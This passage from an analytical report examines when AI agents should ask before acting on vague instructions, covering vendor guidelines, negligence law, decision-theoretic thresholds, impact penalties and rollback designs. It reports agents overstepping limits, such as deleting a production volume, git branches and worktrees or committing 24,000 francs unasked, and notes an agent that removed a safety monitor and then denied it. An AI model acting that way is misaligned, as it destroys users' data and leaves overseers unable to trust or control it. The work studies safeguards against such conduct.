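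Google has published less about its general philosophy, but its technical documentation makes a similar distinction. A sample set of agent instructions for its Gemini models tells the model to consider the consequences of each action. When a search lacks an optional detail, the model should usually go ahead without asking, since the risk is low. For models that operate a computer's screen and mouse, Google's software can mark an action as needing confirmation, and the deployer must then get the user's approval before the action runs. Google's terms forbid deployers to bypass that step, so the safeguard does not depend only on the model's judgement. Microsoft published its own rulebook in September 2026, according to *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026).

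### Guides that tell agents to press on

Model developers also publish prompting guides, which advise deployers and harness makers on wording the standing instructions they give a model. Some of the sample wording conflicts sharply with the principles. OpenAI's guide to GPT-5, from August 2025, includes a sample for customers who want a more persistent agent. It tells the model never to hand the work back because of uncertainty, and not to ask the user to confirm or clarify an assumption, since it can always adjust later. The guide to GPT-5.1, from later that year, includes wording for coding agents that favours action even more strongly. It tells the agent to assume that it should make the change if an instruction is somewhat ambiguous.

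The claim that an agent can always adjust later is true of most code edits but not of a sent email. Just after the sample prompt, OpenAI's GPT-5 guide advises customers to separate safe actions from unsafe ones, and to make the agent quicker to ask before a payment or a file deletion than before a search. A deployer who copies the sample but overlooks this advice gets an agent that is instructed not to ask, even before deleting files.

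The same guide reproduces wording from Cursor, the tool that PocketOS used. Cursor told the model that it should almost never ask whether to proceed with a plan, because the user would see its code edits as proposals and could reject them. That reasoning is sensible for code edits, but it doesn't apply to a deletion request sent straight to another company's server, which takes effect before the user can reject it. Cursor may have changed the wording by the time of the PocketOS incident, but the example shows how a good rule for code edits can do harm once the agent can take other kinds of action.

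OpenAI's later advice is closer to its principles. The sample wording in its March 2026 guide to GPT-5.4 tells the agent to go ahead when the user's intent is clear and the step is reversible and low-risk, but to ask permission for a step that is irreversible or affects the outside world, such as sending, buying or deleting something. The wording is a few lines long, and any deployer could paste it in.

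In its guide, Anthropic warns customers that, without guidance, Claude Opus 4.6 may take actions that are hard to reverse or that affect shared systems, including deleting files. For customers who want the model to ask first, Anthropic supplies instructions that also forbid using destructive actions as a shortcut around obstacles. The warning helps deployers who read it, but it also means that Anthropic had identified this risk in the model and left part of the remedy to its customers.

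Some of the wording that tells agents to press on is justified. An agent that runs overnight with no user present can't get an answer, and one working on a disposable copy of some code can do little damage. The same wording becomes a problem when a deployer uses it for an agent with access to a live database. OpenAI's system of authority levels doesn't fully resolve this, because it is debatable whether a general order not to ask questions explicitly overrides a default about irreversible side effects. A deployer who wants to override that default should have to say so explicitly.

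### Do the guidelines show what reasonable care requires?

A court deciding whether a designer was negligent would want to know what other designers do. The leading American case on such evidence is The T.J. Hooper, which a federal appeals court decided in 1932. Two tugs were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast in March 1928 when a storm sank two of the barges. The tugs had no working radio receivers, so their crews missed forecasts that would have sent them into shelter. Most tug owners did not supply radios then, and the owners of these two argued that they had followed the custom of the trade.

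Judge Learned Hand rejected the argument. He accepted that common practice usually matches reasonable care, but wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new and available devices, and that courts must ultimately decide what care is required. The sets were cheap and reliable enough, and at least one line had equipped its tugs with them. Under the modern rule in the Restatement (Third) of Torts, the American Law Institute's summary of accident law, following custom is evidence of care and departing from it is evidence of negligence, but neither is conclusive.

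A harness maker therefore could not defend an agent that guesses merely by showing that most agents guess. An argument against the maker based on custom has limits too. A custom is what businesses do, and the Model Spec and the constitution state what two businesses want their models to do. If the products behave differently, the documents don't establish a custom. They are better evidence that the precaution is familiar and that leading companies consider it sensible, much as the radios on one line's tugs showed what other owners could have installed.

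OpenAI admitted in the 2025 version of the Spec that its production models "do not yet fully reflect" it, and Constantin reports that the company repeated the admission in October 2026. A week before that, OpenAI had disclosed that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied it. Experiments are needed to measure how often today's models follow the rules on vague instructions, but the admission matters legally whatever the results.

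OpenAI has said openly that its models would sometimes fall short of the Model Spec. This helps the company against a user who claims that the Spec was a promise, but it could hurt in a negligence claim because it shows that OpenAI knew of the gap. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, call the Spec a "north star" and introduce tests of how well models follow it, which also give the company a way to find where they fall short. A designer that knows its model sometimes ignores a rule about irreversible steps has a stronger reason to enforce the rule in the harness. OpenAI itself writes that model behaviour alone can't deal with every risk.

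### When a company breaks its own rules

Courts have long disagreed about whether a claimant may use a company's internal rules against it. In Fonda v. St. Paul City Railway (1898), the Minnesota Supreme Court kept a streetcar company's private rules out of evidence. It reasoned that admitting them would penalize a business for writing careful rules, because each extra precaution would raise the standard it had to meet.

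Many American courts now let the jury see such rules but don't treat them as the legal standard. In Wal-Mart Stores v. Wright (2002), a customer had slipped on a puddle at a store, and the trial judge told the jury that the store's manuals tended to show what Wal-Mart itself recognised as ordinary care. The Indiana Supreme Court ordered a new trial because the legal standard is what a reasonably careful person would do, and a company's manuals may aim higher than that or misjudge what the law requires.

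On this approach, a jury could read OpenAI's email example in a case about deleted mail, but the judge should not tell jurors that any departure from it is negligent. The analogy with a store manual is imperfect because a shop worker who ignores the manual may be personally at fault that day, whereas a model's departure from the Spec results from how the developer trained it or how others configured it. The model's departure is therefore more direct evidence about the product.

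A claimant would also need the right version of the Spec. OpenAI updated it in December 2025, according to OpenAI's release notes, and again in August and October 2026, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*. Under the 2025 text, each model should follow the version it was trained on and ignore earlier and later ones. A deployer's agent may run on a year-old model, and the clause the claimant wants to quote may have a different level of authority in that model's version or may not appear in it.

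Another limit is that the documents are evidence mainly about the companies that wrote them. A small deployer that has published nothing did not adopt OpenAI's standards by buying access to its model. But if its supplier's guide explained which actions should need approval, the deployer may have trouble claiming that it couldn't have known about the danger.

### Would this discourage companies from publishing?

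The Minnesota court's worry is reasonable for AI too. A lawyer who sees the email example used against OpenAI might advise another developer to remove the examples from its guidelines and keep only broad statements about good judgement. Users and researchers would then lose a detailed account of how the models are supposed to behave. Rival companies would lose a text they can copy, as they can with the Spec, which OpenAI has put in the public domain. KIberblick recommends the Spec as a template even for teams that use other companies' models.

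The Indiana court's approach answers part of this worry, since a company can set itself a standard above the legal minimum without that standard becoming the minimum. The US Federal Rules of Evidence give some further protection. Under Rule 407, a claimant may not prove negligence or a defect by pointing to a safety measure that the company took after the injury. A developer that tightens a clause in response to an accident would have a good argument that the rule covers the change, but the rule does not protect clauses it published before the accident.

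Keeping its guidelines private would also give a developer only limited protection. A developer that trains a model to behave in a certain way needs some written account of that behaviour, and in American litigation a claimant can usually demand relevant internal documents. The claimant might therefore obtain the guidelines anyway, and the company would have given up the public credit for them and the chance to show a jury that it had thought about the risk in advance.

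These replies don't fully remove the worry, because jurors may treat a company's own rule as the standard whatever the judge tells them, and a vague document will always be legally safer for its author than a precise one. Courts can reduce the legal risk of writing precise guidelines by using them chiefly as evidence of what a company knew and which precautions it thought workable. A developer that wrote "back up before irreversible steps" in 2025 would struggle to claim in 2026 that nobody had thought of backups, but it could still argue that reasonable care required something less for its particular agent.

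## When is a question worth the interruption?

OpenAI tells its models to ask important questions and skip trivial ones, but it sets no threshold between them. Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, offers a way to calculate one.

### A rule for when to ask

Suppose an agent has settled on the most likely meaning of an instruction. Let p be the chance that this reading is wrong, and L the loss if the agent acts on a wrong reading. Let c be the burden of asking, including the user's time and the break in their concentration. Some users misread a question or answer it without thinking, so let e be the share of errors that the question prevents.

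If the agent acts without asking, the expected loss is p × L. If it asks first, the errors that slip through still cost p × (1 − e) × L on average, and the question costs c. Asking is therefore the better choice when

p × L × e > c

Suppose a user tells an agent to "delete the old backups", and there is a 5% chance that the agent has identified the wrong files. A wrong deletion would cost the user $2,000. A question would prevent 80% of such errors and take about $3 worth of the user's time. On average the question saves 0.05 × $2,000 × 0.8 = $80, so the agent should ask. The question would still be worth asking if the agent were 99.8% sure it had the right files.

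Now suppose the user can restore the files for $20. Asking saves only 0.05 × $20 × 0.8 = $0.80, which is less than the $3 it costs, so the agent should go ahead. The instruction is as vague as before and the agent is no surer of its meaning, but a mistake now costs less.

### Making a step reversible instead of asking

A harness maker can often make mistakes cheaper to undo. Suppose the harness can copy the backups for $1 before the agent deletes them, and restoring from the copy costs $20. Acting on the guess has an expected cost of $100, compared with $23 for asking first and $2 for copying first. Copying is better than asking because it also covers errors that the question would miss. Doing both raises the expected cost to $4.20.

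This works only if the copy is reliable. In the same example, if there is more than about a 3% chance that restoring the files will fail and the user will lose the full $2,000, the question is once again worth the interruption. A designer should treat a step as reversible only if the harness has a tested way to reverse it, which the PocketOS agent did not have.

### Two thresholds instead of one

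Software designers were already weighing the value of a question against the interruption in 1999, when Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* described a Microsoft program called LookOut. "Mixed-initiative" means that either the user or the software can take the next step. LookOut read the email a user had just opened and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. It then did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment.

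Horvitz gave a value to each of four outcomes: acting when the user wants the action, acting when the user doesn't, and holding back in either case. Acting and holding back have equal expected value when the probability that the user wants the action equals the harm of an unwanted action divided by the sum of that harm and the benefit of a wanted one. The software should act only when the probability is above that threshold, which rises with the harm of a mistake.

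If the software can also ask the user a question, two thresholds replace this point. Asking is usually a little worse than acting if the user wants the action, and much better if the user doesn't. The software should therefore do nothing when the probability that the user wants the action is low, ask when it is in the middle and act when it is high.

To apply this to the backups, assume that a correct deletion saves the user $50 in storage fees and that a user who wants the deletion always says yes.

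| Best choice | If a wrong deletion costs $2,000 | If a wrong deletion costs $20 |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the files alone | Less than 90% sure | Less than 13% sure |
| Ask | 90% to 99.8% sure | 13% to 81% sure |
| Delete | More than 99.8% sure | More than 81% sure |

The 90% figure, which may look high, comes from assuming that asking the user fails to catch one error in five. An agent that is only 80% sure shouldn't count on the user to catch a $2,000 mistake. It should leave the files alone until it knows more.

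If a busy user ignored LookOut's question, the program waited for a while, apologised and disappeared without creating an appointment. An agent about to take an irreversible step should do the same rather than treat silence as approval.

*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) updated this approach for language models, weighing what an agent expects to gain from a question against the effort of answering it. The method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in tests that included medical diagnosis and flight booking. But *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) later adapted it for customer-service tasks and found that it didn't reduce the burden on users and produced less benefit per unit of burden.

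The formula's result depends on the estimates that go into it, and a model's estimate of how likely it is to be wrong may be far off. Horvitz allowed for a simpler approach, in which designers or users set the thresholds themselves. A harness maker could do the arithmetic once for each type of action and then, for example, require confirmation before every permanent deletion, regardless of the model's confidence.

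### Losses that fall on other people

Horvitz counted only value to the user, which leaves out harm to other people. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic's article about its coding agent, gives an example. A user said "cancel my job", meaning a task running on a shared group of computers. The agent searched for the job, picked the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it. That job could have been a colleague's. If L covers only the user's loss, a wrong guess seems to do almost no harm, so the designer has to include the colleague's loss too.

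Losses to other people can also make it worth asking before a reversible step. PocketOS got its data back, but too late to help its clients that Saturday. In the invented example, suppose restoring the backups costs the user $20 but the interruption in service costs other people $500. The question now saves 0.05 × $520 × 0.8 = $20.80, so the agent should ask.

Asking the user may not be a good way to protect other people. A user who tells an agent to cancel a job may not know that it belongs to someone else, or may not care. Asking "Cancel this job?" would prevent few of these mistakes. The agent would probably prevent more by telling the user whose job it is, as in "Another account started this job. Cancel it anyway?"

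### When the user is away

Asking costs more when nobody is there to answer. If each hour of delay in deleting the backups costs $1, a question left unanswered for eight hours overnight costs $11 instead of $3, which is still far less than the $80 it saves. Waiting for an answer would probably also have cost Heyneman less than the 24,000 francs his agent promised while he slept.

An agent doesn't have to stop working while it waits for an answer. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) presents a mathematical model with separate penalties for notifying a person, taking up their time, and delaying the task. In the model, an agent with a pending question can work on something else or look for the answer in existing records, and it can withdraw the question if it finds the answer first.

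Wang and colleagues find that an agent with other work to do should sometimes ask sooner. Suppose a purchasing agent doesn't know how long its manager is willing to wait for a delivery. If it still has prices to compare, it should ask straight away and compare them while it waits. If it has nothing else to do, it should check earlier orders before asking. In one numerical example, the chance that the manager has to answer rises from 50% to 75% when the agent has other work, even though the agent follows the optimal policy in both cases. They conclude that designers shouldn't judge an agent only by how rarely it asks.

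When one person supervises several agents, which question to answer first depends on all the agents that are waiting. In one of the paper's examples, with two agents, it is best to answer the more urgent question first, even though the agent asking it has a 75% chance of finding the answer itself. Adding a third agent that can get its answer only from the person reverses the order, because the urgent agent will probably find its own answer and leave the person free to help the third. In simulations, a method that accounted for how the agents' questions delayed one another cut total costs by 18% to 31% on average, compared with three common rules for when to ask. The model assumes that every answer is correct and that the agents know their chances of finding the information. It also doesn't allow agents to guess, so it is a guide to when to ask rather than whether to ask.

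### What a late answer is worth

The benefit of an answer also depends on how much work the agent has already done. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured this with 84 tasks that were each missing a piece of information. The missing piece could be the goal (what to produce), an input (where to find the data), a constraint (a rule or limit) or context. The tasks came from three benchmarks, or standard sets of test problems. These were MCP-Atlas (short jobs using software tools), TheAgentCompany (simulated office work) and SWE-Bench Pro (repairing code).

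The researchers disabled the question tool and inserted the missing information themselves, as a message from the user beginning with something like "By the way". It arrived after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the number of actions the model usually needed when it had full instructions. For comparison, they ran each task with full instructions from the start and with the information missing throughout. They used four models on MCP-Atlas and three on the other benchmarks, and made three attempts at each combination, for more than 6,000 runs.

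The table shows how often at least one of the three attempts succeeded.

| Benchmark and missing information | Full instructions | Told at 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Never told |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas, goal | 80% | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 39% | 40% |
| MCP-Atlas, input | 57% | 46% | 36% | 36% | 32% | 25% | 33% |
| MCP-Atlas, constraint | 12% | 17% | 13% | 13% | 13% | 13% | 12% |
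| MCP-Atlas, context | 80% | 80% | 60% | 60% | 40% | 60% | 60% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, goal | 83% | 86% | 81% | 67% | 81% | 71% | 46% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, input | 83% | 100% | 92% | 79% | 79% | 75% | 63% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, constraint | 81% | 81% | 74% | 74% | 74% | 68% | 56% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, context | 67% | 92% | 92% | 67% | 92% | 92% | 75% |

On MCP-Atlas, learning the goal early was almost as good as having it from the start, but most of the benefit was gone 30% of the way through the task. In one task, the user wanted data for a spreadsheet and the models assumed the wrong file format. When the correction came at 10%, they produced the right format from the start. At 50%, two of the three models had to throw away several actions, and by 90% all three had finished in the wrong format. Missing inputs did less harm early on, because agents could often find the data by exploring.

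Gulati and colleagues attribute the decline to commitment. An answer is worth at most its value at the start multiplied by the share of the work so far that didn't depend on the missing information. In the rule for asking, e shrinks as the agent builds on its guess.

The paper's results only partly support its summary's claim that clarification after the midpoint leaves agents worse off than never asking. The claim is roughly true for missing inputs on MCP-Atlas, but on SWE-Bench Pro, even an answer 90% of the way through a task beat no answer for every kind of missing information. The groups are also small, with as few as five task-model combinations for missing context on MCP-Atlas, which probably explains why some late answers appear to beat full instructions. TheAgentCompany adds little evidence because its tasks were so hard that the models usually failed even with full instructions.

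These benchmarks measure whether an agent finishes its task, but not whether it destroys something along the way. A user's answer about a permanent deletion is equally useful at any point before the agent deletes, but useless afterwards. Just before deleting, the agent can also tell the user exactly which 3,000 messages it will remove. So an agent should clarify what the user wants near the beginning, and ask about an irreversible step just before taking it.

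The researchers also ran 300 sessions on TheAgentCompany in which the models could ask questions themselves. The prompt warned that critical information might be missing and told the models to use the question tool, so they weren't acting entirely on their own initiative. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, on average 43% of the way through, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through. Gemini 3 Flash never asked, despite the prompt.

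GPT-5.2 asked more often than Claude but didn't succeed more often. It succeeded in 3% of its sessions and Claude in 11%, although other differences between the models may explain the gap. Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern in simulated telecoms support. GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions per session, which raised its task score by 5.5 points, while the newer GPT-6-Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9 points.

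### Questions lose force as they multiply

The rule treats each question separately, but people pay less attention after answering many. Claude Code used to request approval by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic reported that users accepted 93% of these requests. The figure had reached 97% by August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading, since most of the commands were probably safe.

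An experiment described in the same article is better evidence. The company had 1,053 paid testers do coding work, and in each session it changed the text of one permission request to show a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

If we use these rates as the value of e in the backup example, an early question saves $17 and a late one saves $5, compared with $80 for an attentive user. If the possible loss were $1,000, the early question would save $8.50, but the late one would save only $2.50, less than the $3 it costs. The danger to the files is the same early or late, so late in a long session the designer needs a safeguard that doesn't depend on the user's attention, such as a copy or a block.

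Each trivial question therefore has a hidden cost. If it makes the user even one percentage point less likely to catch a later $2,000 mistake that has a 5% chance of happening, the expected loss is $1, on top of the time spent answering.

Anthropic had an interest in the result, since it published the experiment to support its decision to replace most of these requests with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers may also be less careful in a test environment than with their own files. In addition, Anthropic found that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code shows them before it starts work, compared with 3% of individual requests. Some of those rejections may be matters of taste rather than errors caught, but users seem to give more thought to one question about a whole plan than to a long series about single commands.

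### How much interruption people accept

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed hundreds of thousands of sessions and found that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. When Claude Code stopped itself, it did so to offer a choice between approaches in 35% of cases, to clarify a vague or incomplete request in 13% and to get approval for an action in 11%. Anthropic's later article *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) adds that users interrupted only slightly more often on complex tasks than on simple ones.

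Anthropic also reported that Claude Code asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real users' coding sessions, found the opposite, with Claude Code asking in 3.0% to 3.2% of turns and users interrupting it in 3.5% to 5.2%. Users also corrected or objected to the agent's work after about 46% of their prompts. The studies used different sessions, so both could be right about their own users. Neither shows how many of the corrections an earlier question would have prevented.

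Experienced users let the agent run without approvals in more than 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for newer users, but they also interrupt it more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5%. Letting an agent run and stepping in when something looks wrong works well for code that the user can change back, but it would not have saved the PocketOS volume, which was deleted in nine seconds.

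An agent that asks for confirmation only before irreversible steps might interrupt people very little. Anthropic used Claude to estimate that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public interface for developers appeared irreversible. Nearly half of all the actions were in software engineering, so an agent that sends emails all day would need to stop much more often.

Too many interruptions can make an agent less useful. According to Anthropic, business customers who switched to the automated check produced about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes). Those customers may have been more productive anyway, and more pull requests don't necessarily mean better software.

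User studies suggest that people want something between constant questions and none. For *When Should Users Check?* (2025), Zhou, Roy and colleagues watched eight people use agents. Seven disliked having to wait until the end to check the work, but one said of checking every step, "I'd rather do it myself." The researchers then had 48 people supervise agents and correct their mistakes. People finished 13.54% faster with checks at calculated points along the way than with a single check at the end, and 81% preferred the intermediate checks. *Hedwig* (2026), a paper on supervising coding agents, reports a survey of 21 experienced users. Eleven wanted the agent to check in at key milestones, and only two wanted to hear from it solely when something risky or unexpected happened.

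Limiting the number of questions also lowers performance. Zhang and colleagues tested eight models with simulated customers and capped them at one, two or three questions per task. The one-question cap cut a measure of the burden on users by 73%, but the models kept only 49% of the extra score that came from asking. With two questions, the figures were 52% and 71%, and with three, 36% and 80%. The models kept 86% to 94% of their total score, but much of that score needed no questions. Telling the models to ask sparingly, rather than capping them, cut the burden by only 16%. The caps didn't apply to confirmations that the service's own rules required, and a harness maker could make the same exception for irreversible steps.

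Whether a question is necessary also matters. Two people who compared conversations with equal numbers of questions usually found those with needless questions more tiring, while the length of the questions made little difference. An agent that asks for something it could have looked up uses up some of the user's patience, which it may need later.

The right value of c also varies from person to person. *Why Bother Me Again?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) simulated four users over four months, with preferences that could differ between work and private life and sometimes changed after a bad experience. A user might let an agent act freely at work but want to approve any message to family. With most of the memory systems tested, agents were no better at choosing the right behaviour than with no memory, and the one system that did help often applied a preference in the wrong setting. For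 now, designers can't assume that an agent will learn how often each person wants to be asked, so the default matters a great deal.

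## What is a conservative reading, and when should an agent refuse?

An agent that doesn't ask can still limit the damage by acting on a conservative reading, the plausible meaning of the instruction that would do the least harm if wrong.

To find the conservative reading, the agent works out what it would do under each plausible meaning of the instruction, and how much harm that action would cause if the user had meant something else. It then picks the action whose worst case is least harmful. If D(a, m) is the damage from action a when the user meant m, the agent chooses the a that minimizes the largest value of D(a, m) over all plausible m.

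Unlike the rule for when to ask, this one does not depend on how likely each meaning is. Even if 95% of people who say "clean up my email" want old messages deleted, archiving is still the conservative reading. The choice therefore depends heavily on which meanings count as plausible, because an agent that considers far-fetched ones will find something wrong with every action. D also has to include the harm of leaving the job undone, or doing nothing would always be the conservative choice.

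### Three versions that can disagree

Caution can mean changing as little as possible, doing only what is easy to undo, or doing only what the user would accept under every plausible meaning of the instruction. These approaches can lead to different actions.

Suppose a programmer tells an agent to "remove the old branches". A branch is a separate line of work on a project's code, kept on the programmer's computer or on a server the team shares. The programmer's computer has 2 branches that nobody has touched for a year, which contain unfinished work that exists nowhere else, and 12 newer ones whose work is already in the main version of the code. The server has another 20, some of which belong to colleagues. "Old" could mean untouched or finished, and "branches" could mean the ones on the programmer's computer or all of them.

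| Version of caution | What the agent might do | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Least change | Delete the 2 untouched branches | The only copies of unfinished work disappear |
| Easiest to undo | Rename all 34 branches so that they start with "archive" | Colleagues can't find their branches until someone renames them back |
| Acceptable under every plausible meaning | Delete the 12 finished branches and list the other 22 | Most of the job may remain undone |

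Git often keeps deleted work for a few weeks, but the programmer has to know how to find it.

The least-change version is unreliable because its result depends on what the agent counts. Two deletions can destroy more than twelve. The easiest-to-undo version ignores how a change affects other people before anyone undoes it. Acceptability under every meaning is the best general test of the three, and it is close to the one OpenAI uses when preferences are unclear. But the agent has to predict what the user would accept, and sometimes no action is acceptable under every meaning.

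Anthropic describes a similar incident at the company, in which a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the branches on the shared server, selected some by a pattern in their names and issued a command to delete them, although the user may have meant only the local ones.

The same test works for permissions. In an example from *Just Do It!?* (2025), a user asked an agent running on GPT-4.1 to share some notes with a person the user barely knew, but didn't specify the level of access. The agent left the setting at "Full Access". View-only access would have been safer, since the user could easily have widened it later.

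### Early attempts to measure impact

Researchers tried to measure side effects before language-model agents were common. They worked with reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to earn a high score, called a reward. A reward can be underspecified, much as an instruction can. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) describe a robot rewarded for crossing a room quickly. If the reward doesn't mention the vase in its path, the robot will walk into it. A ban on all irreversible effects would be too strict, because a robot making an omelette must break eggs.

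Their solution was to subtract a penalty from the reward:

total reward = r − β × d

Here r is the reward for the task, d measures how far the world has moved from some baseline, and β sets how heavily that change is penalized. With a suitable β, the penalty outweighs the few seconds saved by breaking the vase but not the reward for making the omelette.

For d they proposed relative reachability, which measures how many possible states of the world the agent can no longer bring about:

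d = (1/N) × Σ max(R(baseline; x) − R(now; x), 0)

The sum runs over all N possible states x. R(now; x) measures, on a scale from 0 (impossible) to 1, how easily the agent can reach state x from the present one. Taking the maximum with 0 keeps gains from cancelling losses.

A world with only two vases, each intact or broken, has four possible states. While both vases are intact, the agent can reach all four. If it breaks one, it can no longer reach two of the four, so d is 2/4, or 0.5. If it breaks both, it can no longer reach three, so d is 0.75. An older measure was based only on whether the agent could get back to the baseline. It gave the maximum penalty for breaking the first vase, so the agent then had no reason to spare the second.

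Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, generalised the idea as attainable utility preservation. The designer gives the agent a set of extra goals, and the agent pays a penalty for any action that changes how well it could pursue them:

total reward = R(s, a) − λ × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, nothing)

R(s, a) is the task reward for taking action a in state s. Qᵢ(s, a) is the best score the agent could still achieve on extra goal i after that action, and Qᵢ(s, nothing) is the best score it could still achieve if it instead did nothing for one step. The weight λ sets the strength of the penalty.

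Suppose there are three extra goals, on which the agent could score 10, 10 and 5 if it did nothing. Breaking a vase halves the second score, so the scaled penalty is 5/25, or 0.2. With λ at 0.67, the value Turner and colleagues used by default, the agent loses about 0.13. If the route through the vase earns 1, it is worth about 0.87 after the penalty, so a detour that earns 0.9 is better. The extra goals don't have to mention vases. In one of the researchers' test worlds, five randomly generated goals were enough to prevent the side effect.

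### Where the measures went wrong

The choice of baseline caused several failures. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' test worlds, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry person. Agents that compared the world with its starting state took the sushi off the belt, because the person would have eaten it, which is an irreversible change. Comparing the world with what would have happened if the agent had never acted solved that problem but created another. An agent earned its reward by rescuing a vase from a belt, then put it back on the belt to break, because it would have broken without the agent.

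Both teams therefore compared each action with doing nothing for a single step. That comparison can miss delayed effects unless the agent also simulates what happens next. It also depends on doing nothing being safe. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a car on a winding road will crash if the driver does nothing at any moment. Compared with that crash, a driving agent would receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car.

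The penalty can also discourage useful change, because Turner and colleagues penalized improvements as well as losses, partly so that an agent would gain nothing by avoiding its own shutdown. When they raised λ above 1, their agents never reached the goal. Reaching it ended the run and left the agent unable to pursue any of the extra goals, so the penalty was bigger than the reward.

An email agent could not use either formula to decide what to do. Exact relative reachability requires comparing all pairs of possible states, which is practical only in tiny worlds. It also treats all states as equally valuable, so losing junk mail could count as much as losing contracts. Krakovna and colleagues suggested adding weights learned from people, which brings back the problem of finding out what the user wants.

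### From measuring impact to planning the undo

Work on these penalties has continued. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) makes low impact a separate goal that ranks above the task, so that no task reward can justify a harmful side effect. Deferring to a human ranks higher still. In Nayebi's one-step model, the best policy is always to wait for the human's decision when that is possible. In practice, this would mean asking for confirmation so often that users stop reading the requests. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) applies the penalty to language-model agents. It uses several overseers' scores to compare each action with a cautious default, and adjusts the penalty's strength as results come in.

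Other researchers study the narrower question of whether a particular action can be undone. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes an agent's own memory, which software can always roll back, from the outside world, which it can only partly roll back. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores both from a saved checkpoint and keeps notes from the failed attempt. SagaLLM, a system summarised in *POLAR* (2026), prepares a compensating action for each step in advance and runs these actions in reverse order if the job fails. Only 27 of the 435 works surveyed in *Always-On Agents* (2026) offered any form of rollback, and fewer could reverse something like a payment.

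*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) offers the most practical proposal for a harness maker, a set of five classes, each with a default policy. The examples in the table are illustrations.

| Class | Example | Default policy |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Reading a file | Act |
| Restorable | Editing a private file after saving a copy | Act, then notify the user |
| Compensable at a known cost | Booking a room with a fixed cancellation fee | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
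| Hard to recover | Changing who can open a folder | Ask every time |
| Irreversible | Sending a confidential document to a customer | Never act without authorisation |

An action is restorable only if a full record of the earlier state exists, the user can restore that state without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. Archiving an email in a private inbox meets all three conditions, but deleting a message after the recipient has read it fails the third.

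These judgements are difficult even for people. Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 tools, and when Sufi later reviewed a sample with AI help, only 75 of 148 ratings matched the original ones. Most of the new ratings that differed were more cautious than the originals. The classes also didn't reduce interruptions. In 1,209 recorded runs without any attack, the system would have requested approval 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 for a simpler rule based on whether an action reads or changes data.

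### Practical ways to hold back

Archiving before deleting is often the easiest precaution, but a saved copy is only useful if restoring it is safe. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, let someone else change it afterwards, and then undid the agent's edit. Restoring the whole file from the copy erased the other person's work every time. Merging the versions removed only the agent's edit when the two changes were in different paragraphs. When they were on the same line, the merge method left the file alone. A harness should therefore check for later changes before it restores a file.

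The copy also has to include what the user cares about. In Mergify's *the day my ai agent deleted 29 git worktrees*, a programmer approved a request to clean up worktrees, which are separate working folders for different branches. The agent deleted them with an option that turns off Git's protection for unsaved changes. It then reassured the programmer that the branches still existed, but these held only the last saved versions, and the programmer's current work was gone.

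Services can help by offering their own undo, as Railway now does for 48 hours. *NaSh* (2025) proposes that every service include, with each result it sends the agent, whether the action can be reversed and for how long. Some services might be able to cancel an action but not refund the payment.

Choosing the narrowest target means acting only on what the user's words clearly cover. The automated check in Claude Code treats anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, so "clean up my branches" does not permit a mass deletion. Its default rules, which Willison quotes, list deleting branches on the server as destructive. In most of the failures that Anthropic examined, the check correctly detected the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. A request to clean up a proposed code change, for example, doesn't authorise overwriting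 the project's shared history.

A dry run would have helped in both branch cases, because the user would have seen the list of names before anything disappeared. If the data can change between the preview and the real run, a dry run is less useful, and the harness should act only on the items it listed, without repeating the search.

Staged execution means doing a job in parts and checking the result before going on. The order of the parts also matters. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a request to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next departure. Some agents cancelled first and then found no suitable seat, which left the traveller without a flight. A careful agent would look for the new seat first, hold it if the airline allows that, and cancel last.

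For purchases, the equivalent is a spending cap. The cap has to cover commitments as well as payments, because Heyneman's agent committed him to 24,000 francs without paying anything. It should also apply to total spending, or an agent could stay under the limit on each of twenty purchases and still spend far too much.

These precautions are most reliable when the harness enforces them. Ji and colleagues found that agents overstepped most often on the live operations that are hardest to undo, where relying on the model's judgement is riskiest.

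### When doing less does harm

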